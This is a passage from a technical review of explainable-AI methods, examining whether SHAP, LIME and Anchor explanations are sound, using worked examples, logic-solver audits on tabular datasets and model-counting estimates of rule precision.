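The guarantee against repeated rules is weaker for text, because the perturbation distribution depends on the input. Anchor's original procedure replaces words outside the rule with words similar to those in the sentence being explained. Suppose a model classifies "not bad" as positive and "not good" as negative. The altered versions of "not bad" might be "not awful" and "not poor", nearly all of them positive, while those of "not good" might be "not great" and "not nice", nearly all negative. The rule "contains 'not'" could then pass the threshold for both predictions. It would fail if the procedure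 often replaced bad words with good ones. The distribution also depends on the input for images, because the perturbed pictures keep patches of the picture being explained, but two different pictures rarely share a rule.

### Features that belong to no abductive explanation

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) make a more serious charge against SHAP in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. They argue that even when SHAP scores are calculated exactly, a feature that plays no part in guaranteeing the prediction can score higher than one that does. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

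Abductive and contrastive explanations divide features into relevant and irrelevant in the same way, because the two kinds of explanation are dual. An irrelevant feature therefore appears in no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, and in no minimal set whose values can be changed to alter it. The model may still use the feature for other inputs.

Marques-Silva (2026) works through a decision tree with three features in the conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, and x₃ is 0, 1 or 2. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is 0 unless x₃ = 1, in which case it is 4 for x₂ = 0 and 7 for x₂ = 1.

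For the input (1, 1, 2), the output is 1. The only abductive explanation is x₁ = 1, and the only contrastive explanation is to change x₁, so x₁ is the only relevant feature. With all twelve inputs equally likely, the average output is 17/12 if no feature is fixed and 1 whenever x₁ is fixed. If x₁ is not fixed, fixing x₂ alone gives 5/3, and fixing x₃ gives 1/2 whether or not x₂ is also fixed.

| When x₁ is revealed | Change in the average output | Weight | Product |
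|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 − 17/12 = −5/12 | 1/3 | −5/36 |
| After x₂ only | 1 − 5/3 = −2/3 | 1/6 | −4/36 |
| After x₃ only | 1 − 1/2 = +1/2 | 1/6 | +3/36 |
| Last | 1 − 1/2 = +1/2 | 1/3 | +6/36 |

The products add up to 0, so x₁ scores zero even though it alone decides whether the output is 1. By the same calculation, x₂ scores 0.083 and x₃ scores −0.5, although neither can change the output while x₁ stays at 1.

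Marques-Silva compares this tree with another that differs only in two outputs, 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 7. The scores become 0.278 for x₁, 0.028 for x₂ and −0.222 for x₃, so x₁ moves from last to first by absolute value. Both changed outputs belong to inputs with x₁ = 0, and the abductive and contrastive explanations for (1, 1, 2) are the same in both trees.

The calculation can be criticized for treating the classes as quantities, as Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge in later work. If 0, 1, 4 and 7 are only names of classes, an average output of 17/12 means nothing. SHAP can instead explain a number that is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for all others, as in the loan applicant example. With that output, x₁ scores 0.5 in both trees and the other two features score 0. So these trees are a problem for SHAP only if their outputs are quantities, such as counts or prices.

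The charge still holds, however, for some classifiers with only two classes. One example is an alarm that sounds if it isn't muted and at least one of three sensors has triggered. The variable x₁ is 1 if the alarm is muted, and x₂, x₃ and x₄ are each 1 if the corresponding sensor has triggered. All sixteen combinations are equally likely. The alarm is silent at (0, 0, 0, 0), where it isn't muted but no sensor has triggered.

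The only abductive explanation of the silence is that none of the three sensors has triggered. Muting is irrelevant, since the alarm stays silent whether or not someone mutes it. To find the score of x₁, take "the alarm sounds" as the output. If k of the sensors are already known not to have triggered, the chance that one of the others has is 1 − 1/2³⁻ᵏ. Learning that the alarm isn't muted raises the probability of sound from half this chance to the whole of it. All four values of k are equally likely in a random order of the features, so

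φ₁ = 1/4 × (7/16 + 6/16 + 4/16 + 0) = 17/64 ≈ 0.27

The four scores must add up to 0 − 7/16, and the sensors are interchangeable, so each sensor scores −15/64, or about −0.23. The irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. The gap grows with four sensors instead of three, when the absolute scores are 0.31 for the irrelevant feature and 0.19 for each sensor.

The muting feature has a positive score for sound and therefore a negative score for silence. Ranking the features by how strongly they support the actual prediction puts the three sensors first. Many SHAP charts instead rank by absolute value, which puts "not muted" at the top of an explanation of silence.

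Marques-Silva also reports how often such mismatches occur among all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables, each evaluated at all 16 inputs:

| Mismatch | Functions with at least one | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one by absolute value | 61.72% | 105,184 |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% | 43,008 |
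| Both a nonzero irrelevant feature and a zero relevant one | 3.96% | 5,728 |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score of all | 1.90% | 1,664 |

The percentages count functions with at least one bad input, so they overstate how often a single prediction is affected. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at most about 10% of the 1,048,576 pairs of a function and an input, and it ranks first, as in the alarm example, in about 0.16%. The count also gives every truth table equal weight, although most look like random noise and few resemble a model trained on data, so neither figure is an estimate of how often the mismatches occur in practice.

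Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, prove that the main mismatches also occur in larger classifiers, with arbitrarily many Boolean features. For any number of features from four upwards, for example, there is a function for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute SHAP score. They also show that negating a classifier preserves the mismatches, so neither class is less prone to them.

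### Regression and continuous models

In regression, the output is a quantity, so SHAP's averages make sense and the objection about class names does not apply. Létoffé and colleagues start with a model with two binary features, x₁ and x₂. Its output is 1 when x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is 1 − 6α if x₂ = 0 and 1 + 2α if x₂ = 1, where α is any nonzero number.

For the input (1, 1), the four averages are 1 − α with nothing fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed, 1 + α with x₂ fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Fixing x₁ first changes the average by α, and fixing it second changes it by −α. These changes cancel, so x₁ has a score of 0. The score of x₂ is α, which can be arbitrarily large, even though x₂ has no effect on the output when x₁ = 1.

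Applying relevance to regression requires deciding when two outputs count as the same. Létoffé and colleagues treat outputs as the same if they differ by at most a tolerance δ. With α = 1/4, the possible outputs are −0.5, 1 and 1.5. If δ is below 0.5, only x₁ is relevant. If δ is exactly 0.5, then 1.5 counts as the same as 1, and x₂ = 1 becomes a sound explanation too. Users who choose different tolerances may therefore disagree about which features are relevant.

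A model with only three outputs is still rather artificial. Létoffé and colleagues therefore construct a continuous one in which x₁ and x₂ can be any number from 0 to 2. For α = 1/4, the formula simplifies to

- x₁ if x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1
- 2x₁ − 1 if x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1
- x₁ + 7(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) if x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 1
- x₁ − (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 2) if x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 1

Setting x₁ = 1 gives an output of 1 in every line. The pieces also have equal values where they meet, so the output is continuous. Under a uniform distribution, the averages for the input (1, 1) are 3/4, 1, 5/4 and 1, the same as in the binary model, so the scores are again 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

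This model is Lipschitz-continuous, which means that, for some constant C, moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most C × d. Researchers use this property to make models robust against small, malicious changes to an input, but it does not protect the SHAP scores here. Létoffé and colleagues also sketch how to smooth the edges between the model's pieces with polynomials. The smoothed model has as many derivatives as one wants and the same averages, so its SHAP scores stay the same.

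Each of these models has a feature, x₁, that raises the average output in some orders and lowers it in others, by amounts that cancel. The designers chose the numbers to make the cancellation exact. A trained model would rarely give x₁ a score of exactly zero, but a small change to the numbers leaves the score of x₁ near zero and that of x₂ far from it, so the ranking of the two features doesn't depend on exact cancellation.

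### New value functions

The Shapley formula works with any function v that assigns a number to each set of features. The critics don't reject the formula. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the usual choice of v, the expected output, and propose three requirements for a better one:

- The scores must not change if the other classes get new names or numbers, as long as none of them becomes the same as the predicted class.
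- A feature must have a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant.
- The method must also work for classes that aren't numbers.

They study several replacements. The two most important ones are

vₛ(S) = Pr[ f(z) = f(x), given that z has x's values on S ]

vₐ(S) = 1 if vₛ(S) = 1, and 0 otherwise

Under a uniform distribution, vₛ(S) is the precision of the rule that names the features in S. The stricter function vₐ equals 1 only for sound explanations.

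The stricter function meets all three requirements. The proof for relevance starts from the fact that adding a feature to a set never makes a sound explanation unsound, so no change in vₐ is negative. If adding feature i turns an unsound set into a sound one, then some abductive explanation contains i. An irrelevant feature therefore never changes vₐ, and its score is zero. If i belongs to an abductive explanation, adding it to the other features in that explanation raises vₐ from 0 to 1, so its score is positive.

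Whatever order the features are added in, exactly one completes a sound explanation, and a feature's score is the share of orders in which it does so. For the alarm, muting scores 0 and each sensor 1/3. For the decision tree with outputs 4 and 7, x₁ scores 1 and the others 0. Létoffé and colleagues also prove that scores based on contrastive explanations are identical to these. In the reverse order, the feature that completes the sound explanation is the first to make it possible to change the prediction.

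The milder function vₛ is easier to use because it needs only a small change to existing software. The modified tool, sSHAP, replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction matches the one for the focal point and 0 otherwise, then runs SHAP as usual. A mismatch occurs when an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one. On six small decision trees with more than two classes, SHAP produced between 4 and 15 mismatches per tree and sSHAP produced none.

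Those trees are the most favourable test for sSHAP because their mismatches came from treating classes as numbers. For a classifier with outputs 0 and 1, the replacement at most reverses the signs of the scores, so the alarm's muting feature would still have the largest absolute score. Létoffé and colleagues note that vₛ does not remove the problems of Boolean classifiers in general.

The stricter function does not prevent the same reason from appearing for opposite predictions if the reader sees only the top of the list. In a simple example, three people vote yes or no, and the result follows the majority if a switch is on and reverses it if the switch is off. When the switch is on and all three vote yes, the result is yes, and each abductive explanation consists of the switch and two of the votes. The switch completes a sound explanation whenever at least two votes precede it, which happens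 in half of all orderings of the four inputs. It therefore ranks first with a score of 1/2, while each vote scores 1/6.

If the switch is on and all three vote no, the result is no, but the scores are the same as for the yes result, so the top reason for both is "the switch is on". The new scores correctly rank relevant features above irrelevant ones, but the top feature alone may not be a sound explanation. Only the complete set of features with nonzero scores is certain to be one, because it contains at least one abductive explanation.

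### nuSHAP and its comparison with SHAP

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes nuSHAP, a tool that estimates scores based on vₐ. It draws random orders of the features and records which feature completes a sound explanation in each. For models that logic-based software can analyse efficiently, nuSHAP can check soundness over the whole feature space. For other models, it checks only a sample, so its explanations can have counterexamples outside that sample.

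Létoffé and colleagues compared how SHAP and nuSHAP rank features on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The models ranged from logistic regression and decision trees to a neural network. They tested 50 inputs from each tabular dataset and 20 from MNIST, and nuSHAP used the same samples as SHAP. They compared the top five features using rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the highest ranks. It is 0 for lists with nothing in common and close to 1 for identical ones.

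The mean overlap was 0 on MNIST, at most 0.21 on four of the tabular datasets, and around 0.4 on another. It was higher on three datasets with few features, reaching about 0.5 on corral, 0.7 on mux6 and 0.84 on iris. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools. This fits MNIST but not iris, where the mean overlap was 0.84 out of the 0.94 that the settings allow for four features.

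Low overlap between the SHAP and nuSHAP rankings doesn't show which is better. The two methods estimate different quantities, so even their exact values could differ. nuSHAP checked soundness only on a sample here, so its ranking may differ from one based on the whole feature space. With images, very few sampled pictures share any given combination of pixel values, so a handful of pixels can pass the check without being a sound explanation.

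### What Shapley values were meant to measure

A defender of SHAP could reply that it was meant to measure how far each feature moved the expectation, not relevance. The alarm shows that this quantity is meaningful, because someone who learns that the alarm isn't muted has good reason to think a sound more likely. The score of 17/64 correctly measures that change in expectation.

The definition of "misleading" supports this reply to some extent. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* calls scores misleading unless the irrelevant features, and only those, score zero. Any method that measures a change in expectation will therefore fail in some cases. The theorems about Shapley values don't rule this out. They require a score of zero for a feature that never changes v, whichever features are already known. In the tree, x₂ and x₃ do change v, so their nonzero scores break no axiom.

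But the reply conflicts with some of what the method's proponents have claimed. Marques-Silva quotes a 2010 paper by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, which introduced much of the approach. They write that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero, and that the properties of Shapley values ensure that the contributions reflect any effect a feature might have on the output.

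The claim about zero contributions is true if "influence" means changing v for some set of features. The claim that every effect shows up is false even on that reading. In the tree, revealing x₁ changes the average output in every possible order, by −5/12, −2/3 or +1/2, yet x₁ scores zero. The axioms guarantee that a feature with no effect scores zero, but not the converse. A reader who takes a zero on a SHAP chart to mean that the feature has no effect is making a mistake that has nothing to do with abductive explanations.

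The defence also depends on what people use the scores for. A person who wants to know which facts guaranteed a decision, or which ones to change to reverse it, is asking about relevance. If the tree's output were the number of points given to an application, an applicant who relied on the scores would change x₃, which would have no effect. Létoffé and colleagues call for reassessing the most significant conclusions in publications that build on SHAP. Their examples justify this for studies that treated a low score as proof of no influence or a high score as proof that a feature decided the outcome, but not for studies that used the scores only to divide up a predicted quantity.

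The replacement also has a weakness, because vₐ ignores how close a set of features comes to guaranteeing the prediction. In the six-feature classifier above, the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) gets the prediction 1. Its only abductive explanation is "x₁ = 1 and x₆ = 0", so x₁ and x₆ each score 1/2 under vₐ. Yet fixing only x₁ = 1 gives the prediction a probability of 31/32, while fixing only x₆ = 0 gives it 1/2, barely above the 31/64 with nothing fixed. SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0.47 and x₆ a score of 0.16, and this ranking is more informative here for somebody who wants to know what usually drives the model.

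## Checking explanations of trained models with logic solvers

Listing every possible input is practical for a classifier with four features, but not for one with twenty, which has about a trillion possible inputs if each feature has four values. A logic solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints has a solution, avoids this listing because it can rule out huge numbers of inputs at once. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) used a solver to test LIME's and Anchor's explanations of trained models for more than 15,000 inputs, checking each explanation against the whole feature space.

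### From a model to a solver query

The models were boosted trees, a common choice for tabular data. A boosted-tree classifier has one or more small decision trees for each class. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the input and outputs a number. The classifier adds up the numbers from each class's trees to get that class's score, and predicts the class with the highest score.

All of this translates into constraints:

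- Each question, such as "Is the income below 50K?", becomes a variable that is either true or false.
- Each path through a tree becomes an implication: if the answers along the path are these, the tree's number is the one at the end of the path.
- Each class gets an equation that adds up the numbers from its trees.
- The prediction becomes a set of inequalities, which state that the predicted class has a higher score than every other class.

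Let M stand for the constraints that describe the model, E for the explanation and π for the prediction. The solver then has to find a solution to

E and M and not π

Any solution is a counterexample to the explanation. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the explanation is sound. Ignatiev (2020) points out in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* that solvers can also write out the proof for others to check.

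The same query works for other models that have a suitable encoding. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev encode their small OR network, which computes max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0), with the equation x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 = t − s. Both t and s must be non-negative and at least one must be 0, so t equals the network's output. To test the explanation "x₁ = 1" for the prediction 1, the solver fixes x₁ at 1 and searches for a solution with t = 0. The explanation is sound because no solution exists: the left side is at least 0.5 and the right side is at most 0.

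Unlike LIME, Anchor and Kernel SHAP, the solver needs the model's internal structure. A bank could run the check on its own model, but an applicant it declined would not have the access to do so.

A solver can also construct an abductive explanation. XPlainer, which Ignatiev and colleagues built, starts with all of an input's feature values and removes them one at a time. After each removal, it uses the solver to check whether the remaining values still guarantee the prediction, and it restores the removed value if they don't. When repairing a faulty explanation, XPlainer first tries removing the features that the explanation left out, to keep more of the original explanation.

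### The pit viper and the toad

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate the check with a deliberately simple model of the zoo data, which has one tree per class and a single test in each tree.

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 | **0.0079** |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
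| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | **0.0290** | −0.0445 |

The model classifies the pit viper as a reptile. Anchor's explanation is that it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. The toad, another animal in the dataset, has none of these either, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

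The table shows why the rule fails. "No milk" excludes mammals and "no fins" excludes fish, but nothing in the rule excludes the other four classes. Any bird is a counterexample too, because it meets all four conditions and its feathers give "bird" a score of 0.2853. No tree asks about hair or teeth. Those conditions can still raise a rule's precision, because Anchor samples the remaining features as whole rows, and hairless animals differ from hairy ones in features that the model does use. (In one passage the paper prints the third condition as "toothed". That version would exclude birds, but a toad with teeth would get the same scores as one without.)

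XPlainer's repaired explanation has six features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. With these values, "reptile" scores at least −0.0445, whether or not the animal is venomous, and the other six classes score at most −0.0537, so the model always predicts "reptile". The explanation is long because the model reaches "reptile" largely by ruling out the other classes, and each of the six values rules out one of them.

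The reptile tree tests only whether the animal is venomous, yet the repaired explanation omits venom. A second abductive explanation includes venom and omits the tail. It is still sufficient because a venomous animal scores 0.0290 for "reptile", more than the 0.0079 a tailless animal scores for "amphibian". Which explanation XPlainer returns depends on which feature it tries to remove first.

### The audits of 2019 and 2020

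The full audit used five public datasets. The task for *adult* is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and for *lending* whether a loan on the Lending Club website will go bad. *Recidivism* covers people released from prisons in North Carolina, *compas* covers criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending, and *german* covers credit applicants. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model on a random 80% of each dataset. Each model had 50 trees per class, with up to three questions along each path. Using more or deeper trees did not significantly improve accuracy.

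LIME and Anchor then explained the prediction for every distinct input in the data, and XPlainer sorted the explanations into three groups. An incorrect explanation has a counterexample. A redundant one is sound but has at least one unnecessary feature. A correct one is sound and minimal, which makes it an abductive explanation. Ignatiev's 2020 paper repeats the results and adds SHAP. Each cell below gives the percentages of incorrect, redundant and correct explanations, in that order.

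| Dataset (distinct inputs) | LIME | Anchor | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult (5,579) | 61.3 / 7.9 / 30.8 | 80.5 / 1.6 / 17.9 | 70.7 / 10.2 / 19.1 |
| lending (4,414) | 24.0 / 0.4 / 75.6 | 3.0 / 0.0 / 97.0 | 17.0 / 2.5 / 80.5 |
| recidivism (3,696) | 94.1 / 4.6 / 1.3 | 99.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 85.9 / 7.9 / 6.2 |
| compas (778) | 71.9 / 20.6 / 7.5 | 84.4 / 1.7 / 13.9 | 60.4 / 27.8 / 11.8 |
| german (1,000) | 85.3 / 14.6 / 0.1 | 99.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 63.0 / 37.0 / 0.0 |

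Across all 15,467 inputs, about 61% of LIME's explanations, 64% of Anchor's and 58% of SHAP's are incorrect. The rates vary far more between datasets than between methods. One reason is that sound explanations need more features on some datasets than on others. XPlainer's sound explanations averaged 1.4 features on *lending* and 9.0 on *german*, while Anchor's explanations averaged 1.3 and 2.2. If a single feature nearly always determines the prediction, an explainer that finds it will usually be right.

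Anchor has more incorrect explanations than LIME on four of the five datasets, but the table doesn't show that LIME is better. LIME needs the number of features to return as an input, and for each instance Ignatiev and colleagues set it to the length of an abductive explanation that XPlainer had already found. Anchor had no such guide to length and usually returned too few features.

Some later papers on tabular models take these failures as established and don't measure them again. Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues (2024), in *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option*, repeat the criticism that heuristic explanations can fit inputs of different classes, but compare their method with Anchor only on length and speed. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) makes a similar comparison and leaves out fidelity, on the grounds that its explanations are correct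 by construction. The failure rates for LIME, Anchor and SHAP on tabular data therefore come mainly from older audits and depend on what those audits counted.

### What the 99.7% means

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, citing the 2019 and 2020 papers, state that situations like Bessie and Clive's occurred with a frequency of up to 99.7%. The figure matches Anchor's result on *german*, where 997 of 1,000 explanations had at least one counterexample somewhere in the feature space. It doesn't measure the share of applicants who got the same reason as somebody with the opposite decision. To measure that, the auditors would have had to also run Anchor on the counterexamples and compare the rules.

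A search for opposite predictions with identical explanations would have found almost none for Anchor, the method that produced the 99.7% figure, because on tabular data Anchor never returns the same rule for opposite predictions, except through sampling errors.

The critics can answer that one counterexample is enough to support their general claim, which is weaker than their loan story. They add that an explanation with a counterexample gives no indication of why the two predictions differ. On this reading the 99.7% is accurate, but "similar" has to be read broadly. A reader of the loan story would expect two real customers, and the solver may have paired one real customer with a hypothetical one.

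The audit also counts a rule with a single exception as incorrect, just like a rule that is wrong half the time. An Anchor rule on *german* leaves about 19 of the 21 features free to vary. Even if each of those had only two values, the rule would cover 524,288 inputs, and one with a different prediction would make it incorrect. In separate work in 2019, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues addressed this problem by estimating how many inputs contradict a rule.

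### A 95% rule in a 100% test

Anchor's usual threshold allows a rule to have up to 5% exceptions, whereas the solver allows none. The rules that the audit counts as incorrect can therefore include some that meet Anchor's threshold, as well as any that fail it.

The critics can fairly reply that Ribeiro and colleagues describe an anchor in words as a sufficient condition, and that a person who receives the rule sees "if" and "then" without the 5% allowance for error. Anchor also estimates precision from samples, and Ignatiev reports that the precision of its rules over the whole feature space can be well below that estimate. Anchor's rules can also pass the stricter test, as 97% of them did for *lending*.

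These results justify calling the rules unsound, but they don't show that Anchor missed its own precision target. Anchor measures precision on data that resemble the training data, while the solver treats all combinations of feature values equally.

### Scores read as sufficient conditions

LIME and SHAP produce lists of scores, which a solver cannot test directly. The audits therefore tested whether the selected features and their values were a sufficient condition for the prediction. Neither method defines its output that way, and a set of features can fail the test even if the scores used to select it are exactly right.

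An example from Rocha Filho and colleagues makes this clear, although they use it to criticise the reading of weights. A linear classifier has two features between 0 and 1 and predicts the positive class if

−0.8f₁ + 2f₂ + 0.05 > 0

For the input f₁ = 0.0526 and f₂ = 0.3, the result is about 0.61, so the prediction is positive. Suppose an explainer recovers this formula perfectly. Feature f₂ is the top feature because it has the larger weight and contributes 0.6 to the result, while f₁ contributes −0.04. But fixing f₂ at 0.3 is not sufficient for a positive prediction, because the result falls to −0.15 if f₁ rises to 1 and f₂ stays at 0.3. Fixing f₁ at 0.0526 is sufficient, because the result stays just above 0 even when f₂ = 0. A perfect linear explanation would therefore fail the solver's test if the test used its top feature, but pass if the test used a feature that counts against the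 prediction.

LIME selects features that matter to a weighted average over samples, and these often differ from the features that jointly guarantee a prediction. A high failure rate therefore doesn't prove that LIME's linear models fit badly. The requested length doesn't explain the failures either, because XPlainer had found a sound explanation of exactly that length for every input. On *german*, LIME chose an unsound set of that length in 85.3% of cases, and in another 14.6% its set was sound but included at least one unnecessary feature.

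The 2020 paper doesn't state how many of SHAP's features it counted. This makes the SHAP columns harder to interpret, because a longer list of features is more likely to be sound but also more likely to be redundant. On *german*, 37.0% of SHAP's explanations were redundant and none were both sound and minimal.

The critics answer that users need an explanation they can apply. A bank that gives an age range and an income range as its reason has already turned scores into a reason, and the customer will understand it as one. If those features aren't meant to be sufficient for the decision, the explanation implies nothing about any other applicant, and Bessie learns nothing about Clive from hers. This is a fair objection to the bank's letter, but it is weaker against a data scientist who looks at a full SHAP chart and knows that it divides the model's output among the features.

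*Extending XReason* (2025) compares SHAP's and LIME's rankings with those of a formal method on network intrusion data, which doesn't require testing whether an explanation is sufficient. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the average rank correlation was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. The paper presents this as a test of correctness, but two methods that measure different things can disagree without either being wrong. Correlations this low do show that SHAP and LIME can't be used to get the formal ranking.

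### Leaving out impossible inputs

A solver will happily return an unmarried husband as a counterexample unless a constraint forbids it. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, accept that this is a weakness of the formal approach. Their remedy is to add background knowledge B to the query:

E and M and B and not π

B consists of if-then rules about the features, such as "if somebody is a husband, he is married". To find these rules, Yu and colleagues remove the class from the training data and treat each feature in turn as the thing to predict. They keep only rules that have no exceptions in the training data.

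One example is a classifier that predicts a high income for anyone who is married. Among everyone else, it predicts a low income for men who are not husbands and a high income for the rest. It therefore predicts a low income for a separated man who lives outside a family. An explainer might give his sex and living situation as the reason. Without background knowledge, this explanation is unsound, because a married man who lives outside a family would get the prediction "high". The rule "men who live outside a family are separated" excludes that counterexample and makes the explanation sound.

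Such a rule can also exclude people who exist. In this example, it excludes men who live outside a family and have never married, although there are many of them. Excluding them does no harm here because the classifier predicts a low income for them too, but with another classifier they might have been counterexamples.

Yu and colleagues took 24 public datasets and divided the numerical features into four, five or six intervals, producing 62 versions. On each version they trained a decision list (a sequence of if-then rules like the one above), a boosted-tree model and a binarized neural network, whose weights and activations take only two values. The table gives the average percentage of sound explanations, first without and then with background knowledge.

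| Explainer | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.1 → 31.1 | 38.3 → 60.6 | 8.2 → 47.9 |
| SHAP | 49.5 → 91.7 | 72.9 → 93.8 | 58.9 → 95.0 |
| Anchor | 24.0 → 73.9 | 13.9 → 73.0 | 6.6 → 70.1 |

Background knowledge can remove counterexamples but not add them, so each increase is the share of explanations that failed solely because of inputs that this knowledge rules out. Those explanations made up about two thirds of all failures for Anchor, 77% to 88% for SHAP, and 27% to 43% for LIME. Most of the failures that the earlier test would have counted against Anchor and SHAP therefore depended on inputs that contradict patterns in the data. This is a large concession from a team that includes all three people who wrote the 2019 audit.

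The corrected figures may still make the explainers look more accurate than they are. Each rule held for about 99% of new inputs on average, but there were almost 2,000 rules per dataset. If these averages are typical, a new input breaks about 18 rules. The violations may be concentrated in a few unusual inputs, but the solver treats those inputs as impossible, so any real counterexamples among them are not counted. An explanation passes automatically if the values it names break a rule, because no permitted input has all those values and so none can contradict it. The theorems in the paper avoid this case by assuming that the explained input obeys the rules.

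The figures may also overstate how often the explanations are wrong, because an input can satisfy every mined rule and still never occur. The rules capture only regularities simple enough to state in a few conditions.

Another reason SHAP did better than the other two is that Yu and colleagues counted every feature whose SHAP or LIME score had the right sign for the prediction, however small the score. This can make explanations long, and they report that the vast majority of the sound explanations from all three methods were longer than necessary. A chart that shows only the three or four highest-scoring features would probably do worse than 92–95%.

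After this correction, 26–30% of Anchor's explanations and 39–69% of LIME's still had a counterexample, though these rates are much lower than 99.7%.

### Counterexamples close to the input

The LIME paper does not claim that the method's explanations are valid everywhere, and a SHAP score applies to one input. A defender can therefore object that a counterexample from a remote part of the feature space refutes a claim nobody made. Ignatiev anticipates this objection. He grants that such explanations can be seen as local to a single input, but questions how useful they would then be to a human decision maker. He also says that the negative results assume a trustworthy explanation must hold over the entire feature space, and that a formal method can work with a smaller space when only part of it is relevant.

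His reply about usefulness is reasonable but doesn't show that the methods fall short of what is claimed for them. A better reply is that counterexamples can be close to the instance being explained. In the zoo data, the toad matches the pit viper on 12 of the 16 features, not counting the name. It differs only in its legs and tail, and in being neither venomous nor a predator. When explaining the pit viper, tabular LIME's default kernel would give the toad a weight of about 0.8 out of 1. An explanation that fails for the toad therefore fails within the neighbourhood LIME would use.

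Formal researchers have since made locality part of the definition. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) calls such constraints necessary for meaningful explanations of complex models. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, count a set of features S as sufficient for the input x if

the prediction stays the same whenever the features in S keep x's values and the rest take the values of some z with ‖x − z‖ ≤ ε

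When ε is small, the other features can change only slightly. This test is easier to pass than the 2019 test because an explanation that is sound over the whole feature space is also sufficient in every neighbourhood.

Bassan and colleagues applied the test, limited to a neighbourhood, to Anchor's explanations of image classifiers, using 100 images from each of three datasets. Even with this limit, the explanations were sufficient for only 25% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, 17% of the traffic signs in GTSRB and 3% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

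These percentages depend on a verifier called CORA, which computes bounds on a network's possible outputs. In a toy network from the paper, fixing two of three inputs gives a range of 46–55 for the predicted class's score and 15–22 for the other class's. The ranges don't overlap, so the prediction can't change. With only one input fixed, a simplified version of the same network gives ranges of 17–59 and 4–28, which overlap even though that input is sufficient for the original network. *FAME* (2026) calls this incompleteness, meaning that loose bounds can leave a valid explanation unproved. To the extent that the test relied on bounds, the 25%, 17% and 3% are most safely read as the shares of explanations that the verifier could prove sufficient.

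The test is also a worst-case one, covering every combination of small changes to the remaining pixels, even the rare patterns that attackers look for to fool a classifier. Anchor alters whole patches of an image, so it is unlikely to sample such a pattern. A hospital or car maker that has to guard against the worst case would have good reason to reject these explanations. But someone who wants to know which part of a picture usually drives the prediction would need to know how often nearby changes flip it, which a yes-or-no verifier does not measure.

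## Estimates of how often the explanations fail

Finding out how often an explanation is wrong requires counting or sampling the inputs it covers. The result depends heavily on how much weight each input gets.

### Counting the exceptions to Anchor's rules

In 2019, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, turned precision into a counting problem. They combined the model, the rule and the set of permitted inputs into one logical formula, whose solutions correspond to the inputs that the rule covers. The precision is then

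(number of solutions with the explained prediction) / (number of all solutions)

The models were binarized neural networks with three internal blocks of layers and about 25 neurons per layer. All weights and signals in these networks are +1 or −1, so a neuron's weighted sum depends only on how many incoming signals match the signs of their weights. A neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least k of its n incoming signals match, and this condition translates directly into logic. For *adult*, the resulting formula had about 50,000 variables and 202,000 clauses.

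Such a formula has far too many solutions to list, so Narodytska and colleagues used an approximate counter, ApproxMC3. It adds random parity conditions, each of which requires an even (or odd) number of the variables in a random subset to be true. Each condition removes about half of the solutions. Once few enough remain, a solver lists them, and the counter doubles their number once for each condition added. For example, if 60 solutions remain after ten conditions, the estimate is 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440.

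If N is the true count and C the estimate, the counter guarantees that

Pr[ N / (1 + ε) ≤ C ≤ (1 + ε) · N ] ≥ 1 − δ

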